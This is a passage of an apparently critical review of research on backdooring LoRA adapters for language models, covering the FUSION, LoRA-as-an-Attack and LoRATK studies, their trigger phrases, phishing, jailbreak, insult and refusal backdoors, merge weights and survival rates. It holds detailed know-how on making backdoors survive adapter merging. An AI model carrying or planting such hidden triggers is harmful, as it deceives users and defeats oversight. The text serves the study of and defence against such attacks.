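Dong and colleagues also tried both attacks on a model that operates software for its user. FUSION worked in up to 86 per cent of cases when the model ran system commands, but it was ineffective when the model sent email. Ordinary poisoning reached 45 and 63 per cent on the email task at two levels of poisoning, and failed at a third. They suggest that the longer instructions in the email software may have drawn attention away from the link between trigger and target. The same process is supposed to make FUSION stealthy,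 but here it would have stopped the attack from working. They also mention poor training on long inputs, which would explain the failure equally well.

### False activations and near misses

On test messages without the trigger, the finished FUSION adapters almost never produced the attacker's address. The average rate across settings was 0.06 per cent on the 7B model, 0.11 per cent at 13B and 0.01 per cent at 33B. The worst single result was 0.39 per cent, or two answers in a test of 518 messages. If the over-poisoned adapters produced the address without the trigger as often as Dong and colleagues say, fusion removed nearly all of those unwanted outputs.

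These were general questions, however, and few would have resembled the trigger. Dong and colleagues also ran a harder test, although they meant it to measure the attack's robustness. They had ChatGPT rephrase the trigger in 20 ways and tried each version on a fused Vicuna-7B model, whose backdoor responded to the exact wording about 90 per cent of the time. The ten versions that began with "Please" activated the backdoor 81 per cent of the time on average. The other ten, mostly questions and indirect requests, averaged 46 per cent. Rates for individual wordings ranged from 6 to 95 per cent.

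This partly helps the attacker, since users will rarely type a trigger word for word. But the backdoor also responds to loosely related requests for more detail, which people often make of chatbots, so someone using this model for an afternoon could easily see the phishing address. The rates of 46 and 81 per cent are false trigger rates, like the rate below 1 per cent, but they are much higher because these test inputs resemble the trigger more closely.

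### What happened to answer quality

Dong and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Fused models scored close to their harmless counterparts. The largest drop, on the 13B models, was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary poisoning and POLISHED also lowered the 13B scores without any fusion, so fusion may not fully explain the drop. Fusion did little harm to scores on a set of truthfulness tests, and some improved.

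Measures of fluency and similarity to reference answers also stayed mostly steady, but they are crude. Perplexity, for example, is supposed to be higher for less natural text. When asked what it should be called, one fused Guanaco model replied "You can call me Assistant", a short but perfectly good answer that scored 91.39. A longer, chattier reply from a fused Vicuna model scored 12.74.

The similarity scores did fall when few of the training examples were poisoned, and some answers mixed languages. On the largest model, 46.52 per cent of answers to ordinary messages contained at least two languages when 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and 39.96 per cent did when 5 per cent were poisoned, compared with 20 per cent for the base model. Dong and colleagues had trained the adapter longer at these low levels so that it would learn the backdoor. They suspect that the adapter memorised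 parts of its multilingual training data, which then clashed with the model it was added to.

They argue that mixed languages do not mean lower quality, because GPT-4 still rated the answers well. Many users would disagree. Someone who gets part of an answer in a different language from their question has a reason to delete the adapter, and the attack depends on people keeping it.

GPT-4 rated each 33B model's answers to 80 questions as better than, equal to or worse than those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The totals in the last column are sums of the published counts.

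| Partner | Poisoned share of examples | Wins | Ties | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | No attack | 30 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 1% | 33 | 17 | 30 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 5% | 29 | 21 | 30 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 10% | 23 | 35 | 3 | 61 |
| Guanaco | 30% | 30 | 28 | 3 | 61 |
| Vicuna | No attack | 44 | 17 | 19 | 80 |
| Vicuna | 1% | 56 | 10 | 14 | 80 |
| Vicuna | 5% | 13 | 54 | 4 | 71 |
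| Vicuna | 10% | 17 | 52 | 1 | 70 |
| Vicuna | 30% | 42 | 14 | 24 | 80 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that the attack reduced the number of losses in every case but the last. However, the four rows with the fewest losses don't add up to 80, and the paper doesn't account for the 9 to 19 questions missing from each. Even if all of these were losses, the attacked models would still have lost less often than the harmless ones, so that conclusion stands. But the focus on losses leaves out a drop in wins. Vicuna beat GPT-3.5 on 44 questions without the attack, but on only 13 and 17 at the two middle levels of poisoning. Counting all the missing questions as wins would raise these figures to only 22 and 27. Vicuna gave the better answer much less often and tied much more often. The five extra losses in the last row, by contrast, could easily be due to chance.

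People could not tell the attacked models apart from the clean ones. Dong and colleagues recruited 30 computer science graduate students who knew about poisoning attacks. For each of ten questions without the trigger, each student saw one answer from a clean model and one from an attacked model. The student then chose the better answer and guessed which model was poisoned. On both scales, 0.5 means no difference. The fused Vicuna 33B model scored 0.583 for quality, so the students slightly preferred it, and 0.426 for detection, a little worse than guessing.

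This is decent evidence that a user who never triggers the backdoor would not suspect it. The students saw only untriggered answers, because the fake web address had revealed the attack in an early trial. They also saw only a model with the highest level of poisoning, where the mixed-language problem did not occur.

### Did the attack depend on chat data?

Dong and colleagues say the over-poisoned adapter's training data is unrelated to the task of the adapter it joins. Liu and colleagues dispute this in the LoRATK paper, which presents a competing method. The over-poisoned adapter was trained on OASST1, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the adapters it joined were also trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker had therefore used knowledge of the downstream task in practice. They add that Dong and colleagues measured only general abilities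 and never tested an adapter on a specialised task.

The objection about data is strongest for Guanaco, whose developers trained it on OASST1 itself. Guanaco was a worse partner than both Alpaca and LongForm at all three sizes, though by under 3 points except at 13B. It should have been the best partner if similar data preserved the backdoor, so within this small group, a closer match in data did not help. All four partners are general assistants, so the comparison does not test adapters for tasks such as arithmetic or medical coding.

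Similar training data could matter more for usefulness. Most of the over-poisoned adapter's examples were normal conversations, so it was partly a chat adapter. Adding it to another chat adapter adds more of the same skill, which may be why GPT-4 rated some fused models above their harmless versions. Dong and colleagues say that FUSION can improve an adapter's ability to follow instructions. An adapter that must reply with a single number or a working program might get nothing from this extra conversational training, or be harmed by it.

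The complaint about missing specialised tests is hard to answer. MMLU mostly measures what the base model already knows, so an adapter could lose the skill people downloaded it for while its MMLU score barely changed. The paper includes a specialised setting, Chinese medical advice on a model called ChatGLM2, but Dong and colleagues used it only for ordinary poisoning and POLISHED. They ran FUSION only on LLaMA because it had more public adapters to attack.

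Liu and colleagues overstate FUSION's limits in two ways. Most of its results come from chat experiments with phishing links, yet they write that the paper's backdoors were limited to misusing software tools. The method also requires no knowledge of the partner's task, since the attacker can add one over-poisoned adapter to several partners, as Dong and colleagues did with four. But Dong and colleagues lack evidence that this preserves a specialised skill. When Liu and colleagues later ran their own version of FUSION on specialised tasks, its accuracy held up on some and fell sharply on others.

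## The March 2024 test on a mathematics adapter

An earlier test of fusion on a specialised adapter dates from March 2024. In the first version of *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu and colleagues used an adapter that helps Llama-2-7B solve maths problems. The maths score barely changed. One of the two backdoors they tested survived almost completely, and the other lost nearly half of its effect. (The paper's online record now carries the title and abstract of the later LoRATK paper, although the text beneath still describes these older experiments.)

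The first backdoor was content injection, in which the model mentions Amazon when the user asks about OpenAI. The second was sentiment steering, which makes the model write less favourably about a chosen topic.

### Removing parts of a backdoored adapter

Liu and colleagues got the idea of fusion from a maths adapter they had backdoored the slower way, by training it further on poisoned examples. With this adapter, the model mentioned Amazon in 92.5 per cent of the relevant answers. They then tested the adapter with different parts deleted. Deleting the feed-forward part reduced this rate to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the maths test held steady. Deleting other parts weakened the backdoor much less.

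Liu and colleagues concluded that the backdoor lay mainly in the feed-forward part and that the maths skill did not depend on that part. If the two were separate inside one adapter, an attacker might be able to train them separately and add them together afterwards.

This is a reasonable hunch, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The clean adapter's injection rate was zero, so a rate of 35 per cent after the deletion means a good part of the backdoor remained elsewhere. In the later LoRATK experiments, the same deletion left none of the backdoor. The adapter had also learned maths before it learned the backdoor, and the backdoor might be distributed differently in an adapter trained on it from scratch.

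Size is another possible explanation. In Llama-2-7B, the four attention matrices are 4096 by 4096, and the three feed-forward matrices are 4096 by 11,008. An adapter of rank r on all seven therefore has 32,768r parameters in the attention part and 45,312r in the feed-forward part. If the maths adapter covered all seven, deleting the feed-forward part removed 58 per cent of its parameters.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a search for the components that must be removed from an adapter to disable its backdoor. In ordinary adapters covering every layer, these components often made up more than half of the adapter, and they were no more specific to the backdoor than a random selection. Deleting any large enough piece of an adapter might therefore disable its backdoor, so a useful control for the March 2024 experiment would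 have been to delete an equally large random piece.

### What fusion did to the maths score

For the fusion test, Liu and colleagues added a separate backdoor adapter to the clean maths adapter. They measured the maths skill with *MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), a collection of multiple-choice word problems based on questions at the level of graduate admissions tests. The test portion has 2,985 questions, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MathQA*. Multiplying the published scores by 2,985 gives almost exactly whole numbers, so the table also shows them as counts of correct answers.

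| Adapter on Llama-2-7B | MathQA score | Correct answers | Positive rate | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2767 | 826 | – | – |
| Clean maths adapter | 0.3022 | 902 | 76.21% | 0% |
| Sentiment backdoor, further training | 0.2928 | 874 | 31.79% | – |
| Sentiment backdoor, fusion | 0.3012 | 899 | 51.28% | – |
| Injection backdoor, further training | 0.2985 | 891 | – | 92.5% |
| Injection backdoor, fusion | 0.2992 | 893 | – | 90% |

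The positive rate is the share of answers on the trigger topic that express a positive view, so a lower rate means a stronger backdoor.

After fusion, the maths adapter answered three fewer questions correctly with one backdoor and nine fewer with the other. After further training instead, it answered 28 and 11 fewer. A score near 30 per cent on a test of this length has a standard error of about 25 questions, so the drops after fusion are too small to mean much. It is also uncertain whether fusion preserves accuracy better than further training.

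The bigger problem is that the adapter improved the model's score only slightly. Guessing among five options would give about 597 correct answers. The base model got 826, and the clean adapter added only 76 more. If fusion had wiped out that improvement entirely, the score would have fallen by just 2.6 percentage points, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor side effect. The commonsense adapters that Liu and colleagues used for LoRATK raised scores by about 17 points, which makes damage much easier to see.

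Public adapters sometimes contribute little or nothing. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) recommend checking before a merge that an adapter was made for the right base model and that its weight changes are more than trivial. Two of the four candidates they examined for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best weight for a maths adapter in their merge was −0.5, which means subtracting half of it.

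Simply merging four adapters that had passed the checks lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. An attacker using other adapters therefore could not count on the near-perfect preservation seen in the March 2024 test.

### Why one backdoor survived better

Content injection worked nearly as well with fusion (90 per cent) as with further training (92.5 per cent). Sentiment steering was much weaker with fusion, which lowered the positive rate by 25 points from the clean adapter's 76.21 per cent, while further training lowered it by 44 points.

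Part of this gap may come from how the two measures work. The injection rate follows a method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which counts an answer once if it contains the chosen phrase, however often the phrase appears. As an invented example, suppose an answer has ten sentences and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of mentioning Amazon. Then 99 per cent of answers will mention it at least once, and halving the chance for each sentence lowers that figure only to 89 per cent. The injection rate can therefore stay high even when the backdoor becomes much weaker, whereas tone depends on the answer as a whole. Liu and colleagues did not count repeated mentions, so this remains a guess.

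The positive rate does not distinguish neutral answers from hostile ones. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), who introduced sentiment steering in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, counted negative answers when they wanted the model to be negative. They also note that some questions leave little room for steering, such as asking which president Joe Biden served under. Even a perfect backdoor would therefore not bring the positive rate to zero, so the rate after further training is a fairer target for fusion than zero.

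The injection result is also hard to reconcile with FUSION. Liu and colleagues used no special loss, yet kept 90 per cent on a 7B model, the size at which Dong and colleagues' ordinary backdoors almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues' target was a familiar company name instead of an exact web address, and a name is probably easier to produce. A maths adapter may also interfere less than a chat adapter with how the model answers a question about OpenAI.

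A less flattering possibility is that the backdoor was very broad. Dong and colleagues trained their ordinary backdoor adapters mostly on normal examples, which teach the model when not to produce the target, but Liu and colleagues used only adversarial data. An adapter trained that way could make the model mention Amazon in answers about Google, Microsoft or anything else and still score 90 per cent on questions about OpenAI. The maths test would not detect this either, since it only records which of five options the model chooses.

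Liu and colleagues did not report a false trigger rate, so their results cannot show whether the fused maths adapter still had a backdoor or just tended to mention Amazon. Yan and colleagues had already used a test that would have shown which it was. For each topic they attacked, they chose nine contrast topics and wrote 200 test questions on each. Their backdoor raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6 to 72 per cent. The share rose only from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent for DeepMind, the most similar contrast topic, and moved by 2.5 points or less for the other eight.

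The injection test was probably small as well. Every injection rate in the paper is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 test questions. A result of 36 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 77 to 96 per cent. Any rate in that range would still mean a strong backdoor, but the difference between 90 and 92.5 per cent would be a single answer. The paper also doesn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, which later work such as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* does measure.

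### A formula with cross-terms

The published merge formula is a product of sums, so the fused adapter contains cross-terms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar rule in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, but under more favorable conditions. They generally started both adapters from the same random numbers, expecting this to help the adapters combine. They also weighted the adapters by λ and 1 − λ, and chose λ using validation data.

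Under those conditions, merging two harmless adapters reduced accuracy only slightly, from 81.2 to 78.7 on RTE and from 86.8 to 86.3 on MNLI. The formula in *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* has no weights, so it adds both adapters at full strength. An adapter made by someone else would also rarely share the backdoor adapter's starting point.

The maths score held up anyway, which shows that cross-terms do not always ruin a merge. It is unclear whether they weakened the sentiment backdoor. Repeating the test with the exact sum would separate the effect of the cross-terms from the effect of adding a second adapter. It would also show whether the 90 per cent injection rate depended on cross-terms that happened to help. Liu and colleagues switched to the exact sum for LoRATK, but they also changed the models, tasks and backdoors, so comparing the two sets of results cannot separate these effects.

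### Adding a second harmless adapter

People who want a model to be good at two things sometimes merge two adapters themselves. Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives such a merge by combining a maths adapter with a coding adapter, one infected and the other clean. They do not say how they infected the adapters for this test. Further training seems more likely than fusion, because the sentiment backdoor was stronger after this merge than in the fused maths adapter. If so, these results cover only one fusion, by the user, rather than two in a row.

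| Combination | MathQA | MBPP (coding) | Positive rate | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.3136 | 0.228 | 78.33% | 0% |
| Infected maths (sentiment), clean coding | 0.3069 | 0.208 | 45.38% | – |
| Infected maths (injection), clean coding | 0.3052 | 0.198 | – | 80% |
| Infected coding (sentiment), clean maths | 0.3122 | 0.204 | 60% | – |
| Infected coding (injection), clean maths | 0.3072 | 0.206 | – | 55% |

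The paper's discussion of this test gives a positive rate of 51.28 and an injection rate of 90 per cent, but those numbers come from the earlier fusion experiment. The figures above are from the results tables.

All five combinations beat the base model on both tests, so a user would still have a reason to keep them. The merge of the two clean adapters also beat each adapter alone. This clean merge is the right baseline for the other four combinations, which contain backdoors. Compared with it, they gave 4 to 25 fewer correct answers in maths and scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower on MBPP, the coding test. The MBPP scores differ by multiples of 0.002, which fits a test of 500 problems, so the largest coding loss would be 15 problems.

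The backdoors were weaker but still worked, and they stayed stronger when the maths adapter carried them. With injection in the maths adapter, 80 per cent of answers mentioned Amazon, compared with 55 per cent when it was in the coding adapter. Sentiment steering followed the same pattern. The coding adapter's injection backdoor may have started out a little weaker, since further training had given it a rate of 85 per cent against 92.5 for maths, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The two adapters' updates may have differed in size, or the cross-terms may have favoured one arrangement. Liu and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They later tried fusion as a defence, by adding an adapter trained on normal answers about the trigger topic.

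### Moving the adapters to Llama-2-chat

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs a separate backdoor for every variant of a model. They took adapters made for Llama-2 and attached them, without fusing in a second adapter, to Llama-2-chat, a version that Meta had trained further for conversation and safety.

| Adapter on Llama-2-chat | Task score | Positive rate | Injection rate |
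|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2841 (maths), 0.138 (coding) | – | – |
| Clean maths | 0.3065 | 75% | 0% |
| Maths, sentiment backdoor | 0.2998 | 53.84% | – |
| Maths, injection backdoor | 0.3035 | – | 60% |
| Clean coding | 0.124 | 72.51% | 0% |
| Coding, sentiment backdoor | 0.104 | 58.71% | – |
| Coding, injection backdoor | 0.106 | – | 15% |

The maths adapter transferred fairly well. Its clean version added about 67 correct answers, close to the 76 it had added on Llama-2, and the infected versions kept most of that gain. The injection rate was 60 per cent, so the backdoor had weakened but would still appear often.

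The coding adapter was a poor candidate for an attack on this model. Even without a backdoor, it made the model worse at coding, and both backdoors lowered the coding score further. Only 15 per cent of answers mentioned Amazon. A user who tried the adapter on a few programming problems might delete it before the backdoor had any effect.

Llama-2-chat has the same architecture as Llama-2 and started from its weights, so partial transfer between them is weak evidence that the backdoors would transfer to unrelated models. Liu and colleagues stress that the backdoors worked despite the chat model's safety training. But that training mainly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and does little to stop it from mentioning Amazon or being lukewarm about a topic. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests would have been a much harder test.

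## LoRATK: one backdoor adapter for many task adapters

The March 2024 test covered one maths adapter and two backdoors, too few to tell whether a single backdoor adapter could work for many kinds of task. Liu and colleagues tested this in a much larger study, published in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They call the attack LoRATK, for LoRA-as-an-Attack. In the simplest version, the attacker trains a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward matrices, then adds it to any task adapter for the same base model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor nearly always survived, and the task adapters kept most of their accuracy except at coding. Results on two other models were much less consistent.

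### The set-up

The study uses ten benchmarks. Eight test commonsense reasoning with questions about everyday situations and school science, MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and MBPP tests the writing of short programs. The commonsense tests share one training set, so three kinds of task adapter cover all ten benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained these adapters themselves instead of downloading them, and made each kind in five layouts: QV, QK, QKV, QKVO, and QKVO plus FF (the full layout).

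The study tested three backdoors. The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the insult backdoor makes it abuse the user, and the refusal backdoor makes it turn down ordinary requests. Depending on the setup, each triggered input contains either one of three triggers, chosen at random, or all three. Unless otherwise stated, the study's figures below are for the single-trigger setup.

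The scoring relies on matching words. A jailbreak counts as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal, and the other two backdoors count as successful if it contains the expected kind of wording. The published rates move in steps of about 1 per cent for jailbreaks and 0.5 per cent for the others, which suggests 99 and 200 test prompts respectively.

### Results on Llama

Each cell gives the average task accuracy, followed by the average attack success rate if there is a backdoor. The averages cover all three backdoors and all five layouts.

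| Task | Task adapter alone | Same-module fusion | FUSION | Feed-forward-only fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 87.53 | 85.86 / 55.33 | 80.88 / 89.53 | 84.82 / 95.83 |
| MedQA | 65.03 | 60.17 / 84.83 | 60.86 / 98.86 | 62.68 / 98.00 |
| MBPP (coding) | 43.7 | 18.56 / 96.43 | 27.41 / 99.56 | 34.87 / 99.60 |

In same-module fusion, the backdoor adapter has the same layout as the task adapter, so an attacker would need a separate backdoor adapter for each layout. Feed-forward-only fusion needs just one, and it also gave the best balance of the two scores. On the commonsense tests, its accuracy was about one point lower than that of same-module fusion, but its success rate was 40 points higher.

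The base model with no adapter scored 70.38 on the commonsense tests, so the fused adapters kept about 84 per cent of the improvement that would attract users. On MedQA, the fused adapters lost a little over two points.

Average coding accuracy fell from 43.7 to 34.87, about a fifth, and the loss depended heavily on the adapter layout. QKVO adapters lost about two points, while QV, QKV and full-layout adapters lost 12 or 13. With combined triggers, the average fell only to 40.72.

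Liu and colleagues do not give the base model's scores on MBPP and MedQA. This omission matters because the attack depends on offering users an improvement. If Llama alone scores above 34.87 on MBPP, the average backdoored coding adapter is worse than no adapter, and a user would have little reason to keep it.

Fusion is probably not the main cause of the coding loss, because the slower methods scored even lower. Training from scratch on a mixture of coding and backdoor examples gave a score of 16.88, and training a finished coding adapter further on backdoor examples gave 10.55. Mixed training had barely lowered scores on the commonsense tests. Coding ability may be easier to damage because one wrong line makes a program fail, while a model can pick the right option out of four even if its writing has deteriorated.

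Liu and colleagues also tested combined triggers with an adapter that imitates Sheldon Cooper, a character from *The Big Bang Theory*. Feed-forward-only fusion lowered the adapter's roleplaying score from 26.79 to 26.16 and gave the backdoor a success rate of 96.40 per cent. FUSION lowered the roleplaying score to 6.10.

### What the FUSION column measures

These comparisons look bad for FUSION, but they probably don't test its central idea. Dong and colleagues' method depends on the special loss behind over-poisoning, which Liu and colleagues don't mention when describing their version. They say only that they train a backdoor adapter in the full layout and add it to whatever task adapter is available.

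Their results suggest that they left it out. When the task adapter also has the full layout, same-module fusion and their version of FUSION are the same operation unless the backdoor adapters were trained differently. On Llama, the two methods have identical scores to two decimal places for all three backdoors on all eight commonsense tests, which would be very unlikely if the training had differed. The FUSION column is best read as a test of a full-layout backdoor adapter, and it provides little evidence about whether over-poisoning preserves specialised skills.

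### Stored in the feed-forward part, or just out of the way?

Liu and colleagues argue that feed-forward-only fusion works because a backdoor resides mainly in the feed-forward part. To support this, they ran a more thorough version of the March 2024 removal test on a full-layout adapter with the insult backdoor, removing every possible combination of its five parts except all five at once. The backdoor's success rate was 100 per cent in the 15 cases that kept the feed-forward part and zero in the 15 that removed it.

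That result is very clear, but it covers only one backdoor on one model. As in the March 2024 test, size could also explain some of it, because the feed-forward part holds about two thirds of the numbers in a full-layout adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Backdoors can also work without that part. When Liu and colleagues trained QV adapters further on backdoor data, all three backdoors reached 100 per cent with no feed-forward changes. The removal test therefore shows where training puts a backdoor when every module is available, but not that a backdoor has to go there.

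Another explanation is that the two adapters interfere less because they change different matrices. The commonsense success rates on Llama allow a partial check:

| Task adapter's layout | Same-module fusion | Feed-forward-only fusion |
|---|---|---|
| QV | 41.83 | 96.16 |
| QK | 34.00 | 96.99 |
| QKV | 42.83 | 93.66 |
| QKVO | 96.50 | 97.33 |
| Full | 61.50 | 95.00 |

In the first three rows, feed-forward-only fusion both moves the backdoor to the feed-forward part and removes its overlap with the task adapter, so either change could explain the results. The last two rows show that a backdoor can survive fusion without being in the feed-forward part, and that it can survive an overlap. With QKVO adapters, same-module fusion put the backdoor entirely in attention, where it overlapped completely with the task adapter, and it still worked 96.5 per cent of the time. With full-layout adapters,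 the feed-forward backdoor overlapped with the task adapter's feed-forward changes and worked 95 per cent of the time, although Liu and colleagues gave it extra weight in that case.

Another comparison suggests that how the backdoor adapter was trained matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues took only the feed-forward part of a full-layout backdoor adapter and added it to QKVO task adapters. Its average success rate was 63.65 per cent, compared with 97.33 per cent for an adapter trained on the feed-forward part alone. For the refusal backdoor, the rates were 26.5 and 95 per cent. Both backdoor adapters were in the same place and neither overlapped with the task adapter, so location and overlap don't explain the gap.

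In the removal test, a feed-forward part cut out in this way worked perfectly on its own, at least for the insult backdoor. But as with the over-poisoned adapters, a 100 per cent success rate before fusion does not show how much the backdoor can weaken before it starts to fail. An adapter that has only feed-forward matrices must learn the whole backdoor in them. A full-layout adapter learns it using the attention matrices as well, so its feed-forward part may have been only just strong enough to work alone.

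Overlap does seem to matter on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, where the feed-forward backdoor worked 89 to 99 per cent of the time with commonsense adapters that changed only attention, but 37 per cent of the time with full-layout ones. Yet it worked at least 98 per cent of the time with full-layout medical and coding adapters. On Llama, same-module fusion also worked least well with commonsense adapters. These adapters may have weakened the backdoor by changing the model more than the others did, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the size of the updates.

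The missing experiment is the reverse arrangement, with a backdoor in attention and a task adapter in the feed-forward part. These would not overlap either, so if the backdoor survived equally well, avoiding overlap would be the better explanation. If it failed, the choice of the feed-forward part would itself matter.

### Query-key adapters and the refusal backdoor

The worst result by far came when Liu and colleagues added the refusal backdoor to a commonsense adapter on Q and K. Accuracy fell from 86.71 to 57.63, well below the base model's 70.38, so the adapter would be useless to anyone who downloaded it. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its score fell from 88.20 to 29.40.

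The most likely cause is that the model refused ordinary questions, although refusals and wrong answers both count as errors in an accuracy score. The backdoor adapter was not simply broken, because a QV task adapter still scored 86.98 when combined with it. It also changed none of the matrices that the QK adapter changed, so the damage must have come from the two adapters interacting as the model ran.

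It is unclear why QK adapters are so vulnerable. They don't change the content that attention moves, so they may be less able to keep the model answering. It may also matter that Llama already refuses some requests but doesn't normally insult users, since the insult backdoor left the QK adapter at 85.75.

This one result accounts for about 70 per cent of the accuracy that feed-forward-only fusion lost on the commonsense tests. FUSION did even worse on the same combination, scoring 11.13. Without that combination, the average rises from 84.82 to 86.77 for feed-forward-only fusion and from 80.88 to 85.86 for FUSION, so the gap between them shrinks from about four points to one. The commonsense results therefore depend mostly on a single combination, yet Liu and colleagues cite them as their example when they say that FUSION often causes unacceptable drops in task performance.

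They also ran every experiment only once, because there were so many combinations. Averaging over layouts and backdoors reduces noise in the figures but does not show whether a second adapter trained the same way would behave the same. The QK result could come from a real weakness of that layout or from one unlucky training run.

In practice, this would matter little to an attacker because the four most common layouts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which don't include QK, account for 789 of the 796 shared adapters that Liu and colleagues counted.

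### Fixed replies and varied replies

The insult and refusal backdoors were originally each meant to make the model give one fixed reply, whatever the user asked. These backdoors survived fusion poorly. Liu and colleagues then used another language model to replace the fixed replies in the training data with varied ones of the same general meaning. The table gives average success rates on Llama over the five layouts, in per cent, including both trigger arrangements.

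| Backdoor | Method | Fixed reply | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Same-module fusion | 0.60 | 27.55 |
| Insult | FUSION | 23.25 | 86.95 |
| Refusal | Same-module fusion | 7.20 | 41.45 |
| Refusal | FUSION | 36.45 | 91.90 |

The jailbreak backdoor already had varied replies, because each one answered a different request. It survived at least 96 per cent of the time with both methods.

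The improvement is too large and consistent to dismiss, even with single runs. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that fixed replies merge badly because language models do not normally learn to give the same answer to everything.

Training may also have changed the weights less when there was only one reply to learn. Once a model reliably produces a single sentence, its loss is close to zero and further training changes the adapter little. The resulting update would be small, so it would work perfectly by itself but a larger task adapter could easily overwhelm it. Varied replies keep the loss higher for longer. Comparing the sizes of the two updates would test this.

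The result also fits an idea suggested by FUSION's incomplete web addresses, that fusion damages exact targets more than loose themes. An insult can lose its intended wording and still be an insult, but a single wrong word makes a fixed sentence fail. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, though, since a looser target gives the model more ways to succeed. The new replies were also harsher than the old ones, so variety was not the only change.

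With the insult backdoor, varied replies raised commonsense accuracy by at least six points for both methods. With the refusal backdoor, they made the backdoor stronger but lowered FUSION's accuracy from 80.74 to 76.00.

A defender who tests only with a fixed reply can therefore greatly underestimate the danger of fusion. Same-module fusion with a fixed insult succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, which on its own would suggest that the attack doesn't work.

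### More weight can weaken the backdoor

Liu and colleagues tried four settings on Llama to test whether giving a backdoor more weight in the sum strengthens it. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate.

| Task weight : backdoor weight | Feed-forward-only fusion | Same-module fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 : 0.5 | 86.65 / 66.63 | 86.63 / 33.96 |
| 1 : 1 | 84.89 / 91.43 | 86.53 / 45.13 |
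| 1 : 1.5 | 70.57 / 70.99 | 74.45 / 72.92 |
| 1 : 2 | 64.80 / 63.74 | 62.93 / 61.74 |

With feed-forward-only fusion, raising the backdoor's weight above the task adapter's lowered both accuracy and the backdoor's success rate. At double weight, accuracy fell below the base model's, and the backdoor worked less often than when both weights were a half. With same-module fusion, the success rate rose to 72.92 before falling, but accuracy dropped by 12 points at the same time.

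In a single layer, a larger weight can only increase the backdoor's contribution, so the fall in success must come from the rest of the model. A plausible explanation is that the oversized update pushed the model so far from its normal state that it stopped writing coherent text. Incoherent text would neither answer the benchmark questions correctly nor match the expected insults and refusals. Reading some of the answers would settle this, but the paper contains no examples from these settings.

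The best weight also depended on the task adapter. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the backdoor extra weight when the task adapter had the full layout. These task adapters kept an accuracy of 87.13 and a success rate of 95 per cent, even though extra weight did so much damage on average. Perhaps the task adapter's own feed-forward changes partly counteracted the backdoor, which would explain why the backdoor needed more weight and why the extra weight did less harm. The headline success rate of 95.83 per cent comes from weights chosen to suit the task adapter's layout, and is a little higher than the 91.43 per cent achieved with equal weights for all layouts.

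The same-module figures also contain a discrepancy. At equal weights, the table above gives a success rate of 45.13, while the main results give 55.33 for what appears to be the same experiment. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the settings were the same, differences of ten points between methods may mean very little.

### Mistral

Feed-forward-only fusion did much worse on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

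| Task | Task adapter alone | FUSION | Feed-forward-only fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 86.18 | 85.39 / 68.63 | 80.54 / 82.36 |
| MedQA | 60.00 | 56.77 / 97.86 | 42.22 / 98.99 |
| MBPP (coding) | 34.3 | 29.08 / 99.63 | 14.45 / 98.92 |

It lost 18 points on MedQA and more than half of its coding score. FUSION had about the same success rate but kept far more accuracy on both tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to the model family, especially on specialised tasks.

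But the merge weights also differed. On Mistral, the backdoor had extra weight in feed-forward-only fusion and equal weight in FUSION, so the table mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the weights. The two effects can be separated for QKVO adapters, because the paper includes a variant of feed-forward-only fusion that amounts to the same operation for this layout but uses equal weights.

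| Task, QKVO adapters | Task adapter alone | Equal weights | Extra backdoor weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 86.58 | 86.26 / 68.50 | 85.60 / 89.33 |
| MedQA | 62.22 | 60.15 / 99.00 | 47.58 / 99.33 |
| MBPP (coding) | 35.0 | 32.13 / 99.33 | 18.13 / 99.33 |

The extra weight made the backdoor much more reliable on the commonsense adapter, with little loss of accuracy. On the other two adapters, it barely improved the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points. At least for this layout, most of the damage on these two tasks therefore came from the extra weight, not from the method failing on Mistral.

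This is better for the attacker than the first table suggests, but it also shows a limit of the "train once" idea. An attacker can use the same backdoor adapter for every task, but the best weight varies by task. Using one weight for all of Mistral's task adapters would mean either a weak backdoor in some or poor accuracy in others. Finding a good weight for each adapter would take some testing but no training.

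### A failure on Qwen that the text does not discuss

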